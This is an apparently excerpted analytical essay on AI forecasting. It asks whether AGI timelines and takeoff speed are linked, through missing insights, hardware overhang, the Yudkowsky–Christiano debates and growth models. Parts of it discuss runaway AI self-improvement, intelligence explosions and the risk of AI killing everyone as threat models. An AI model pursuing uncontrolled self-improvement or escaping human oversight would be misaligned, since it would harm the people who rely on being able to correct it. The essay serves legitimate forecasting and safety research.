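A big final jump is also different from a short takeoff, measured here as the time AI takes to go from having half of the missing ability to having all of it. If two insights are missing and each takes eight years on average, the first brings AI to the halfway point and the second comes about eight years later. If twenty are missing and researchers find one every six months, the second half takes about five years, so takeoff is shorter even though each jump is smaller. Takeoff is instantaneous only if a single insight is missing.

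In this model, the rate of discovery links the two forecasts more reliably than the number of insights does. Doubling the rate halves both the wait for AGI and the time AI takes to cross the second half of the gap. So if two forecasters agree on the number of insights and disagree only about how fast researchers find them, the one who expects faster discovery will forecast both a shorter timeline and a faster takeoff.

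### Why a late discovery might mean a fast takeoff

The model stops when AGI arrives. What happens next may depend on how much computing power is available by then, which gives a forecaster who believes in missing insights a reason to expect both a late date and a fast takeoff.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) made this argument in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. ("Singularity" here means the arrival of human-level AI and the intelligence explosion that might follow.) They began with an argument from several well-known AI researchers, who expected processing power beyond that of the human brain to be cheap within a few decades. Programmers would then probably write the software for human-level AI within another two decades, these researchers argued, so human-level AI would probably arrive before 2060.

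Critics usually attack the second step, because people could have a fast enough computer without knowing how to make it think. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about the talk, Sandberg (2010) reported mixed evidence. Better hardware had brought impressive gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought larger ones. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

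Shulman and Sandberg took this as a sign that AI has serial bottlenecks, meaning steps that people must complete one after another. Algorithmic inventions are rare. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't achieve what a thousand people would in ten years, because each experiment takes time and researchers need its results to design the next.

They then compared two situations. If hardware is holding AI back, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run it, on one of the largest computers in the world. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so at first the intelligence explosion can go only about as fast as hardware improves. If software is holding AI back, hardware will keep improving long after it could have supported a human-level AI. When someone finds the missing algorithm, there will be a hardware overhang, and the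 hardware's owners can immediately run many copies of the AI, or a faster or larger version. On AI Impacts' definition, the overhang also includes computers busy with other work, if people can divert them to running the AI.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a project can only just afford to run one human-level AI on today's hardware, but nobody knows how to write it. Suppose also that the same budget buys twice as much computing power every two years.

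| Years until someone finds the algorithm | Copies the project can then run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 |
| 20 | About 1,000 |
| 40 | About 1 million |

Sandberg concluded that software optimists should expect an early and fairly gradual intelligence explosion, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. He thought it was "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". If he was right, the familiar pairing of long timelines with slow takeoff is the one combination that needs special explanation.

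He also had practical worries about the late, sharp case. After decades of disappointing results, few people would be preparing for a breakthrough, and whoever made it would have strong incentives to rush ahead and neglect safety. He considered slowing the growth of computing power, but doubted that anyone would want to. Another option was to speed up research on brain emulation, so that emulations might arrive while hardware was still scarce. But if neuroscience were the obstacle, spare hardware would build up before emulations arrived, too.

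Sandberg admitted that the argument was general and "maybe not too deep", and it has some gaps. A late insight produces a sharp transition only if it is also large. A late transition could still be smooth if hardware stops improving or if software progress comes from many small insights. In the second case, the system just before AGI would be nearly as capable as AGI and would already be running on the available computers, so switching them to the newer system would change little.

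The early case may also be less gentle than Sandberg suggested. He assumed that the first AI would need nearly all of its owners' computing power to run. But if training takes far more computing power than running the trained system, the computers that trained the first AGI could run many copies of it as soon as training ended, even if software had never been the obstacle.

The serial bottleneck is also in tension with the conclusion. If ten times as many human researchers can't do ten years of work in one, it is unclear why a million copies of an AI researcher could. Running the AI faster would help more than copying it. Salamon (2011), who worked at the same institute as Shulman, argued in an essay on the intelligence explosion that software minds can think faster when they move to faster hardware. She added that if software is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI may be able to run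 far faster than a person from the start. Faster thinking would shorten the part of research that consists of having ideas, but not the month that an experiment might take to run.

### An attempt to count the insights

These arguments leave the rate of discovery unknown. In about 2018 the Median Group, a research group interested in AI forecasting, tried to measure that rate by compiling a list of past insights and building an interactive model based on it. A reply to the forum question *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML* describes the list as an attempt to include every conceptual breakthrough in AI above a certain level of significance.

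Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, later summarized the model. It counts discoveries that its makers judged at least as significant as LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s that can retain information over long sequences. It fits a straight line to the number of such discoveries since 1945 and extends the line forward. Users then enter their own beliefs about what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found, or choose a standard curve, the Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the total is very large. The model calculates the chance that AI arrives by each year from the line and the share.

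The resulting forecast is very long. Epoch AI lists a 4% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median later than the year 3000. (It estimated some of the figures in its table by interpolation.)

A simplified version of the calculation assumes that researchers made all the discoveries on the list at a steady pace over the 73 years from 1945 to 2018. If those discoveries are 90% of what AGI needs, the rest will take another 8 years at that pace. If they are half, the rest will take 73 years, and if they are 10%, it will take 657. The dates depend on the fraction of insights already found, so they are the same whether AGI needs 20 insights in total or 2,000. Hanson's estimate from subfields used the same arithmetic, with researchers' impressions of progress in place of a list.

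The claim that "AGI needs few insights" is ambiguous. It can mean that few insights remain compared with the number already found, which implies an early date if progress continues at the historical pace. It can also mean that the total is small because each insight is large. Only this second meaning gives a reason to expect a big jump at the end, but it implies nothing about the date.

The median is so late because, under a Pareto distribution, every doubling of the number of insights found has the same chance of completing the set. I put that chance at 14% to roughly match Epoch AI's numbers. At a steady pace, the first doubling after 2018 takes 73 years, the next 146 and the one after that 292. The chance of AGI is then 14% by 2091, 26% by 2237 and 36% by 2529, and it doesn't pass 50% until after 3500. So the very late median comes from combining great uncertainty about the total number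 of insights with a pace that never increases, not from the history of AI.

The list is also open to dispute. The person who asked the forum question wanted an independent list and invited both theoretical ideas, such as the perceptron (an early neural network), and landmark applications, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat leading players at the board game Go. A list that includes applications will be longer and may show a different trend. People also need time to recognise which ideas matter, so any such list probably undercounts recent insights, which would make progress look steadier than it is. Epoch AI's staff gave this model 3% when they divided their trust among five models of AI timelines.

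### Insights of different sizes

Both the illustrative model and the Median Group's count treat every insight as equal. Suppose instead that one of five missing insights supplies 60% of the missing ability and the other four supply 10% each. If they arrive in random order at the same overall rate, the date of AGI does not change, since it still depends on the fifth arrival. The last insight still fills 20% of the gap on average, but it now has a one-in-five chance of filling 60% and a four-in-five chance of filling 10%.

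The order may not be random, however. If the large insight is harder to find, it will tend to come last. Suppose five searches run at once, four for small insights that take 8 years each to find on average and one for a large insight that takes 40. The large insight then comes last about 68% of the time, and the average wait for AGI is more than 40 years. Someone who believes AGI needs one large, difficult insight should therefore expect a late date and a large final jump, even before counting the hardware that would build up in the meantime. Some forecasters today who are waiting for a new AI paradigm hold a similar view.

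AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that abruptly and clearly contributed more to progress than usual. This is evidence against treating all advances as equal. But the researchers were looking for abrupt progress, so their count does not show how common such events are. Progress in the technologies they measured also may not resemble progress towards general intelligence.

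### Growing research effort

The constant-rate assumption matters even more for the date. Epoch AI notes that the Median Group's straight line could be wrong in either direction. Researchers may have found the easy insights first, in which case future ones will take longer, or growing investment may speed up discovery.

If the number of insights found doubles every 25 years in the simplified version of the Median Group's model, later doublings no longer take longer than earlier ones. The median date for AGI then moves from after 3500 to about 2133, even though the beliefs about how many insights AGI needs stay the same.

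The effect depends on how well extra effort turns into discoveries. Suppose two insights are missing, researchers currently find them at a rate of one per 40 years, and research effort doubles every decade.

| How the rate of discovery responds | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Chance of AGI within 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 3% | 26% |
| It grows with the square root of effort | 4% | 64% |
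| It grows in proportion to effort | 5% | 97% |

Growth hardly changes the chance of AGI in the next decade, but it has a large effect after 40 years. If Shulman and Sandberg were right that insights depend on serial steps, the first or second row is more realistic, and the date of AGI remains late and uncertain.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explored a similar choice without counting insights. He treated AI research as a series of attempts to build AGI, each with the same unknown chance of success, and used the failures so far to estimate that chance. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains how failure should change a forecast. Someone who starts with a 1-in-100 chance per attempt and sees 100 attempts fail might lower the estimate to 1 in 200. Someone much more confident in the same starting estimate might lower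 it only to 1 in 110. The same reasoning applies to a forecaster waiting for a single insight, since every year without it is some evidence that it is hard to find.

Davidson's results depend on what counts as an attempt. When each calendar year is one attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. When an attempt is a 1% increase in the total work that researchers have done, the chance is 8%, because a growing field makes more attempts each year. When an attempt is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system so far, the chance is 15%. Davidson gave the three definitions equal weight.

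These estimates are rough, and their ranges overlap a great deal, running from 1.5% to 9% for calendar years and from 2% to 25% for computing power. Davidson also left out direct evidence about how close current systems are to AGI. He tried a version in which AGI requires success at several independent tasks, which is closer to a model with several missing insights. Epoch AI reports that such extensions changed the final figures little.

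Growing research effort affects takeoff speed as well as the date of AGI, because the last insights arrive closer together. Suppose five equally important insights are missing and researchers start by finding one every eight years, exactly on schedule. If the rate stays constant, AGI takes 40 years, and the last two insights take 16 of them. If the rate doubles every decade, AGI takes about 19 years, and the last two insights take about 5. A forecaster who expects research to keep speeding up therefore has a reason to expect both an earlier AGI and a faster approach to it, even if she thinks no insight matters more than the others.

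## 2016 to 2021: Yudkowsky and Christiano on a missing core of intelligence

In January 2016 Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had avoided predicting dates, wrote on Facebook that he had seen a sign that AGI might be close. The AI company DeepMind had just reported that its program AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion five games to none and won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs.

Yudkowsky wrote that self-driving cars were no such sign, and neither was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Chess programs like Deep Blue search through huge numbers of possible moves, which works badly in Go. Human masters learn to judge a Go position by intuition, and Yudkowsky thought they could do so because the brain's way of learning carries over well to new problems. AlphaGo's neural networks seemed to have acquired a similar intuition, since even without looking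 ahead they played as well as strong programs that simulated thousands of games. A single network design had also recently learned to play many old computer games.

His argument had four steps:

1. AlphaGo arrived at least a decade earlier than the trend in computer Go implied.
2. The likely explanation is that human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that existing algorithms have begun to reach its foundations.
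3. If so, researchers have less left to discover than most people assume, and little time may remain.
4. A new algorithm can also raise ability abruptly, even when no AI is improving itself, so progress does not always follow a smooth curve.

The third step supports a short timeline. The post contains no forecast of takeoff speed, but the fourth step removes a main reason for expecting a slow takeoff. Yudkowsky drew the fourth step directly from AlphaGo's jump, and the second step explains why such jumps would happen. If a few components make up most of intelligence, each adds a lot. This is the clearest case of one premise about insights supporting both short timelines and fast takeoff.

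But the second step combines two claims. The first, that intelligence is simple, supports sudden jumps but doesn't indicate when they will happen, because people can take a century to find something simple. The second, that existing algorithms have reached the foundations, supports an earlier date. It doesn't support a jump, because if researchers had already found everything important by 2016, only engineering and more computing power would have remained, and ability might have risen smoothly. So the premise supports both short timelines and fast takeoff only if researchers have found enough to be close but still lack a piece large enough to make a big difference.

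AlphaGo came earlier than expected. In 2014 Bostrom had written that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade, but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Christiano at first thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump, but in 2021 he measured it on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaGo's strongest successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of normal progress in roughly five. After considering better hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano guessed that it was about ten years ahead of schedule.

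Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about the cause of AlphaGo's jump. People had invested very little in computer Go, and DeepMind replaced individual programmers with a large team and far more computing power. Big gains are easy to find in a neglected field. If that explains the whole jump, AlphaGo is poor evidence that intelligence is simple. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since DeepMind succeeded with neural networks that also work on other problems. Still, Christiano's explanation weakens the inference from AlphaGo to a general claim about intelligence, and both forecasts depend on that inference.

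### Christiano's case against a secret sauce

Christiano had set out his own view in "Takeoff Speeds", an essay from 2018. He defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy. World output must double over some four-year period, and that period must end before the first one-year period in which output doubles. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the later debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, notes that output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of about 3% a year. A four-year doubling takes about 19% a year and a one-year doubling takes 100%. Christiano was not certain of a slow takeoff. According to Alexander, he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. (Christiano also argued that a slower takeoff brings powerful AI sooner.)

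The weakness of this measure is that it depends on how quickly companies and governments adopt AI as well as on what AI can do. When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone, partly because he thought regulators would keep useful but limited AI out of much of the economy. If AI can design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, people don't get it much sooner, because approval takes far longer than design. Two forecasters could therefore agree completely about the technology and still disagree about whether takeoff will be slow by Christiano's measure.

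Christiano doubted that AGI depended on a secret sauce. He argued that technologies seldom worked that way in the past, and that earlier AI applications, which he considered the closest comparison, had depended relatively little on key insights. He also considered a special kind of secret sauce called universality, which would let an AI keep learning on its own and, given enough time, reach any level of ability. He argued that if universality is very useful, developers will give up speed or spend more money to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. He thought researchers could already build such a system, but that it would be too slow to be worthwhile.

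Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights would not necessarily be 95% as capable as one with all 20. AlphaGo added only a little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. A year before Bitcoin, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% as many transactions.

His point depends on how insights combine. If each of 20 insights contributes separately, 19 of them give 95% of the result. If the system works only with all 20, 19 give almost nothing. The last one then appears to supply everything, although it is no deeper than the others. Forecasters can therefore believe that AGI needs many modest insights and still expect a sudden jump at the end. They would have no particular reason to expect that jump soon, because researchers must find all 20 first.

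Christiano agreed that a single missing trick often prevents an individual AI project from working. He did not expect this to happen at the leading edge of the field, where many well-funded teams have already found the easy improvements. That seems right for tricks that improve existing systems, because developers can see the benefit of adding one. His argument is less reassuring about a design that performs badly until it is complete, because developers would have little reason to keep funding it.

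### Chimpanzees, humans and brain size

Yudkowsky's old comparison of chimpanzees with humans was the most awkward evidence for Christiano to explain, because a small biological change seemed to have had an enormous effect. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to use technology, do science or build a culture, so fairly simple changes might have made them much better at all three. He thought progress is usually steady on whatever a process optimizes and can be sudden on everything else. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to improve steadily.

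Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to create a sales department. Once the company creates one, its sales go from almost nothing to millions of units. This looks like a sudden leap in ability, but a company that had cared about profit all along would have started selling much earlier.

Christiano also argued that the plausibility of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the leap from chimpanzees to humans. Suppose a forecaster initially gives a 20% chance that intelligence, unlike most technologies, improves in jumps. She also thinks that if it doesn't, there is a 50% chance that evolution would still have produced the leap, for the reason Christiano gave. The leap is then at most twice as likely if intelligence improves in jumps as if it doesn't, so it can raise her estimate from 20% to no more than 33%. If she gives Christiano's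 explanation a 10% chance instead of 50%, her estimate could rise to 71%. Yudkowsky thought that theories that explain away the few inconvenient cases often deserve a low starting probability.

Yudkowsky accepted that AI might become general along a different path, because developers, unlike evolution, are aiming for generality. But natural selection could have added only a limited number of genes since our common ancestor with chimpanzees. He argued that if so few changes made so many new activities possible, there must be designs in which a small addition produces a very wide range of abilities. This is a good argument that such designs are possible, but it does not show that AI developers will find one before they build less general systems that transform the economy, which Yudkowsky needed to show against Christiano's forecast.

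In a second conversation a week later, Cotra asked what would change if the difference between chimpanzees and humans were mostly brain size. Yudkowsky said this would be a very different world and would affect his views on takeoff. If evolution had simply added more of the same and got predictable returns, intelligence would be less strange and less dangerous. Christiano did think the difference was mainly size, or changes that usually come with size.

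Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours. He added that large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than our ancestors could, because the extra energy would have been a smaller share of what their bodies used. He concluded that our ancestors must have had better algorithms, which made each addition to the brain more valuable. Cotra pointed out that elephants have fewer connections between brain cells, and Christiano said that elephants need much of their brain to run a large body. Christiano also noted that brains had been growing unusually fast in primates and birds long before humans appeared.

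Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky had argued for better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not for a major new one between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his model did not require the later improvement in the same way, though he still expected many changes to brain circuitry in that period. This concession weakens the case for a key insight, because if most of the algorithmic progress happened before the chimpanzee and human lines separated, the leap in human intelligence may have come from enlarging a design that already worked.

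The two men also found no disagreement about the number of insights. Christiano was willing to believe that humans differ from their smaller-brained ancestors by something like the difference between two neural network designs, the LSTM and the newer transformer, if Yudkowsky would accept about ten similar steps earlier in evolution. Yudkowsky asked whether 27 such steps, with 243 before them, would be acceptable too. Christiano said they would, and Yudkowsky said he was confused again about what they disagreed on. Christiano then added that 27 steps of that size were not really plausible. If their dispute had been rooted in the number of insights, one of them should have objected to these numbers immediately.

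### Whether GPT-3 lacked a core

They disagreed more clearly about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It is a large transformer trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Christiano did not think it lacked any "core of generality". He expected its successors to improve smoothly to human level and beyond as developers made them bigger, perhaps with a different training objective. He thought developers would have crude versions of reasoning and research within five years, but not human-level ones.

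Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had learned an enormous number of shallow patterns that did not generalise far beyond its training data. He predicted that a model able to persuade people of its intelligence in an informal test, perhaps GPT-6, would contain at least one major change in architecture. When he discussed GPT-3 later in 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher he had been debating about the difficulty of AI safety, he conceded that its success was some evidence for people who believed in scaling, because one of them had more or less predicted it. He was still not convinced that the same architecture would match a person if enlarged to 300 trillion parameters, more than a thousand times GPT-3's size.

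Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had specific ideas for building AGI without simply enlarging existing networks, but he would not describe them. If they were right, publishing them would help someone build a dangerous AI, and if they were wrong, they would not support his argument. That is a reasonable policy for someone with his fears, but it also means that nobody else could check his main reason for believing that something was missing, so that reason is weak evidence for anyone else.

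Ngo looked for a test on which he and Yudkowsky would disagree. He expected AI without general intelligence to become better at science than a person of low ability, since such people are rarely any good at science. Yudkowsky suspected that it would stay below even that level. His prediction was bold, but he allowed for many impressive results that he would not count as science. He said a future model might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by recombining arguments from the internet. Well-reviewed papers written by AI would not have changed his mind either, because he had so little faith in academic publishing. Ngo replied that this made it harder to find a test.

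### What a missing core does to the date

In 2021, Yudkowsky still believed that intelligence has a core that could produce a sudden jump, but he was less willing to say that existing methods had nearly reached it. He had a rough feeling that AI had progressed faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020.

Yudkowsky also declined to give a date. He said he would not be surprised if the final stage began in 2022, but he was admitting ignorance, in reply to people who felt sure that it could not. He would be only mildly surprised if AI was important in ten years but AGI had not arrived. In their conversation, Cotra assumed that he gave more than a two-thirds chance of catastrophe by 2030. Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, later corrected this misunderstanding. Christiano nonetheless believed that Yudkowsky's timelines were shorter than his own.

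Machine translation shows why Yudkowsky found dates so hard to predict. He guessed that GPT-3 already contained enough understanding to translate between Chinese and English like a native speaker, if researchers knew how to train it. They might work out how very soon, or they might miss some simple trick for 20 years and then realise that it would have worked in 2020.

The two halves of the 2016 premise give four possible positions.

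| | Existing methods have most of what AGI needs | Something large is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence has a simple core** | Early date, possible jump (Yudkowsky in 2016) | Unpredictable date, fast takeoff (Yudkowsky in 2021) |
| **Intelligence has no such core** | Date depends on the cost of scaling, gradual takeoff (Christiano in 2021) | Late date, gradual takeoff (Hanson in 2012) |

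A forecaster who moves from the top left to the top right keeps her reason to expect a fast takeoff but loses her reason to expect AGI soon. The bottom left doesn't guarantee an early date either. AGI could still be decades away if nothing is missing but it needs far more computing power than anyone can afford.

Short timelines and fast takeoff are usually paired, but a missing core can make short timelines less likely and fast takeoff more likely. In an invented example, a forecaster gives even odds that scaling existing methods is enough. If it is, she gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within ten years and takeoff a 30% chance of being fast. If a core is missing and takes 40 years on average to find, the chance of AGI within ten years falls to 22%, but she puts the chance of fast takeoff at 70%. She treats arrival date and takeoff speed as independent within each case.

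Overall, she gives a short timeline a 51% chance and a fast takeoff a 50% chance. If the two were independent, she would give about 26% to both together, but she gives about 20%. Evidence that a core is missing would make her expect later AGI and a faster takeoff. Short timelines and fast takeoff are therefore negatively correlated in her forecast, even though both depend on what she believes about a key insight.

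Christiano had a different reason to connect an early date with a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's forecast would change if the world transformed in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if AI was rebuilding the solar system in 2025, some of his important assumptions must have been wrong. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before anything so extreme happened, and heavy investment was his main reason to expect smooth progress. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. On this reasoning, a very early AGI might arrive suddenly because the industry had not had time to mature, whether or not anyone had discovered a key insight.

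### The Wright brothers and the atomic bomb

Christiano had asked believers in a secret sauce for their best historical examples. Yudkowsky named humans and chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, AlphaGo, the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2, the transformer, and the Wright brothers. He argued that earlier aircraft did not fly, so they were not slower versions of the Wright brothers' plane. The brothers succeeded by focusing on stability and building a wind tunnel.

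Bensinger suggested that the disagreement was about secrets, important facts that few or no people know and that give whoever finds them an advantage. The two sides understood the Wright brothers differently. In a discussion with Ngo and colleagues later that month, Christiano accepted that the brothers knew some things that others did not. But their first plane was nearly useless, and engineers had to improve it a great deal before aircraft mattered. He thought few people had worked on the problem because an early plane was worth so little. In his view, valuable inventions usually take a lot of work, and the prospect of a large reward attracts more people to do it.

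Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work. He thought a project might take 20 or 200 people, and that adding more core researchers often stops helping at around 50. But he thought Christiano needed further assumptions to conclude that several competitors would each spend $10 billion on slightly worse versions first, or that those versions would already be very useful.

The atomic bomb is a better example for Yudkowsky because the first bombs destroyed cities. Christiano called it the most extreme case he could think of, and still less extreme than what Yudkowsky expected from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars. According to Christiano, the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending at the time, and the project made up a couple of percent of that American spending. He thought that with a few more years and a few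 tens of billions more dollars, nuclear weapons would have become significantly better value than conventional ones, but not absurdly so. Yudkowsky suspected that, after the fact, someone can find a measure by which almost any invention looks gradual.

Both men could choose examples that suited them, so a systematic count should help. AI Impacts found ten abrupt jumps in 37 technological trends. This shows that such jumps happen, but it doesn't imply a 27% chance that AGI will involve one, because one trend can contain several jumps and the trends cover different lengths of time. We also can't tell from the count whether the jumps happened mostly in neglected fields, as Christiano would expect, or also in fields with heavy investment.

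Whether progress looks like a jump also depends on what people measure. One commenter on the debate cited the rocket that launched the Sputnik satellite as an example of a sudden leap in how far away a country could deliver a bomb. Another replied that the rocket's range was only about twice that of a Second World War bomber. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 changes society completely, even though the rate of technical progress is the same.

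The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a hypothetical figure to show how the record of past technologies could affect a forecast about AI. If one technology in 20 had made an immediate, unusually large difference to the world, he would start with a 5% chance that AI will do the same, then look for a feature of AI that justifies a higher number. For nuclear weapons, that feature was entirely new physics. Shah would have changed his mind about AI if general intelligence were a different kind of thing from what neural networks do, but he saw no good reason to think so.

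Bensinger thought people should estimate the effects of AGI from what general intelligence can do, not from a general count of inventions, because physics does not limit how much a new device can change the world. He pointed to humans as an existing example of general intelligence taking over the world. Christiano and colleagues found that this makes the argument circular. The bomb is a good precedent only if AGI needs something fundamentally new, so the bomb cannot also be evidence that AGI needs it.

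### Sudden takeoff without a secret sauce

Some of Yudkowsky's arguments for a sudden takeoff don't depend on a secret. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which each atom that splits can cause others to split. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits each split causes. If a reaction starts with a million splits and the factor is 0.999, only about 45 occur in the 10,000th generation. If the factor is 1.001, about 22 billion do. An ordinary engineering improvement could raise the factor from 0.999 to 1.001.

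Christiano preferred to ask how long each AI system would need to reach runaway self-improvement without human help. He guessed that this time halves every year. At that rate, a system that needs two years would be built about 13 years before one that needs two hours, so the slower system would reach runaway self-improvement first and takeoff would take years. He thought AI would take over its own improvement once it could do the work about as fast as human researchers. If AI's output had been doubling every year until then, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three.

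Everyone in the conversation agreed that GPT-3 would never improve itself, however long it ran, so at some point in AI development the time a system needs to improve itself must fall from infinity to a finite number. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the first finite number to be small and Christiano expected it to be large, and Christiano said this was probably their main disagreement. Both views are compatible with this change happening soon or much later.

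Another commenter on the debate proposed that small differences in design might matter enormously near the level of general intelligence, even if there is little or no secret sauce. Yudkowsky often pointed out that the brains of exceptional people differ only slightly from everyone else's. The commenter suggested that small advantages in learning build on each other. A child who is slightly more curious than a classmate may get almost the same marks at ten. But she reads more, chooses better books and learns better ways to learn, and by the end of university her classmate cannot keep up.

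An AI might cross a similar threshold during training, when it becomes able to tell which advice about thinking is worth following. It can then use the best of what people have written to improve how it learns, which helps it find more good advice. The commenter imagined giving many copies of a 12-year-old 1,000 years to study the internet. They would probably produce little of value. Copies of the same person at 19 might do extremely useful research, or they might also fail.

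This idea attributes fast takeoff to high returns to intelligence instead of key insights. It is compatible with the view that existing methods are enough to reach AGI, so a forecaster can combine it with a short timeline. She still needs a separate reason for the early date, such as a belief that training AGI will be cheap. The evidence for the idea is thin, because it comes mainly from an imagined experiment and comparisons between people. The commenter allowed that ability might rise gradually between the ages of 12 and 19, in which case there would be no threshold.

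## 2018 to 2022: whether one forecast can be inferred from the other

A forecaster can infer the speed of takeoff from the date of AGI, or the reverse, without any belief about insights. Between 2018 and 2022, AI safety researchers worked out two ways to do this, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether a slow takeoff means AGI will come earlier or later.

### How useful early AI could bring AGI forward

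In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) gave a reason to expect AGI earlier. He thought people disagreed mainly about what happens in the years before AI becomes incredibly powerful. In a fast takeoff, systems short of AGI matter little, and economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems are already transforming the world when AGI arrives. Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner.

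In an April 2022 post called *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, the AI researcher Francis Rhys Ward explained why gradual takeoff should also bring AGI itself forward. Weak but useful AI can do part of the research. Its success attracts money, talent and computing power, which lead to better AI, which attracts still more. AI also takes over jobs, which frees people to work on AI. In a sudden takeoff, AI gives little help until the end, so people have to do nearly all the research.

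Ward's post illustrates the same point with a graph. The height of each curve is the speed of AI research, so the area under it is the amount of research people and machines have done. If AGI takes a fixed amount of research, that area must be the same in both scenarios. The curve for a sudden takeoff stays low for longer, so it takes more years to reach that area.

The effect seems real, and Davidson included it in his later model. He reports in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that counting the work of systems short of AGI makes timelines shorter. But the size of the effect depends on whether AI research can use more help. One commenter on Ward's post pointed out that a gradual takeoff saves no time if the field already has all the resources it can use.

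If this were the only connection, forecasters who expect a slow takeoff would tend to expect AGI sooner, which is the opposite of the usual pairing.

### What weak AI shows about the date

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris explained why the usual pairing of short timelines with fast takeoff might be reasonable anyway. He had once accepted Christiano's conclusion but came to think that slow takeoffs "cause shorter timelines, but are evidence for longer timelines".

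Shlegeris argued that forecasters who expect a slow takeoff think AI will become very useful well before AGI, so they can conclude that AGI is far away if AI cannot yet earn a trillion dollars a year or behave as competently as a bee. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff can't conclude this, because they expect AI to look unimpressive until shortly before AGI. He thought this was why belief in slow takeoff went with belief in long timelines among the people he knew who thought a lot about AI safety.

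An invented example shows how this produces the pairing in someone who at first sees no connection between date and speed. She gives even odds to slow and fast takeoff, and in either case thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 40 years. She also believes that in a slow takeoff, AI would earn a trillion dollars a year at least ten years before AGI. AI doesn't earn that yet, so she rules out a slow takeoff that reaches AGI within ten years. That leaves 40 possible years with a fast takeoff and 30 with a slow one, all equally likely.

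| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Share with fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| AGI in 20 to 40 years | 20 | 20 | 50% |

Her short timelines now imply fast takeoff, as does any forecast of AGI within ten years. She has assumed nothing about key insights, training costs or bottlenecks.

Someone who finds short timelines hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff could revise either belief. In a comment on the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Kokotajlo reasoned that if AGI arrived in 2030 after a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, world output should be doubling in 2029 and should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028. He saw no sign that this was about to happen. Faced with this tension, Cotra and Christiano mostly doubted that AGI would arrive within ten years, while Kokotajlo mostly doubted that takeoff would be slow. The same observation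 therefore moved them towards opposite forecasts on both questions.

Shlegeris's inference depends on good evidence that AI is weak, and revenue is poor evidence because companies adopt AI slowly. A commenter on Ward's post added that a developer making very fast progress might not bother to sell its current models, because it expects better ones soon. Research could then be accelerating gradually while AI earned little, and a forecaster who looked only at revenue would overestimate the time until AGI. Comparing AI with a bee avoids this problem, but it is harder to decide what would count as matching a bee. The inference also weakens as AI becomes more useful, because more of the expected early effects have appeared.

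### A growth model with a movable threshold

Shlegeris had shown that two effects work against each other, but not which is stronger. The AI researcher Sammy Martin replied with a mathematical model he had published a few weeks earlier in *Modelling Continuous Progress* (Martin, 2020). The model adapts an equation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which an AI's ability grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve.

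Martin assumed that resistance falls as ability *I* rises. A constant human effort *c* then makes ability grow exponentially, so d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. Once the AI can apply all its ability to improving itself, the effort becomes *c* + *I*, and growth explodes. Bostrom's version switches from one equation to the other when AGI arrives. Martin wanted the AI's contribution to build up over time, so he multiplied it by a fraction *f* that depends on ability:

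d*I*/d*t* = *I*(*c* + *fI*), where *f* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*(*I* − *A*)))

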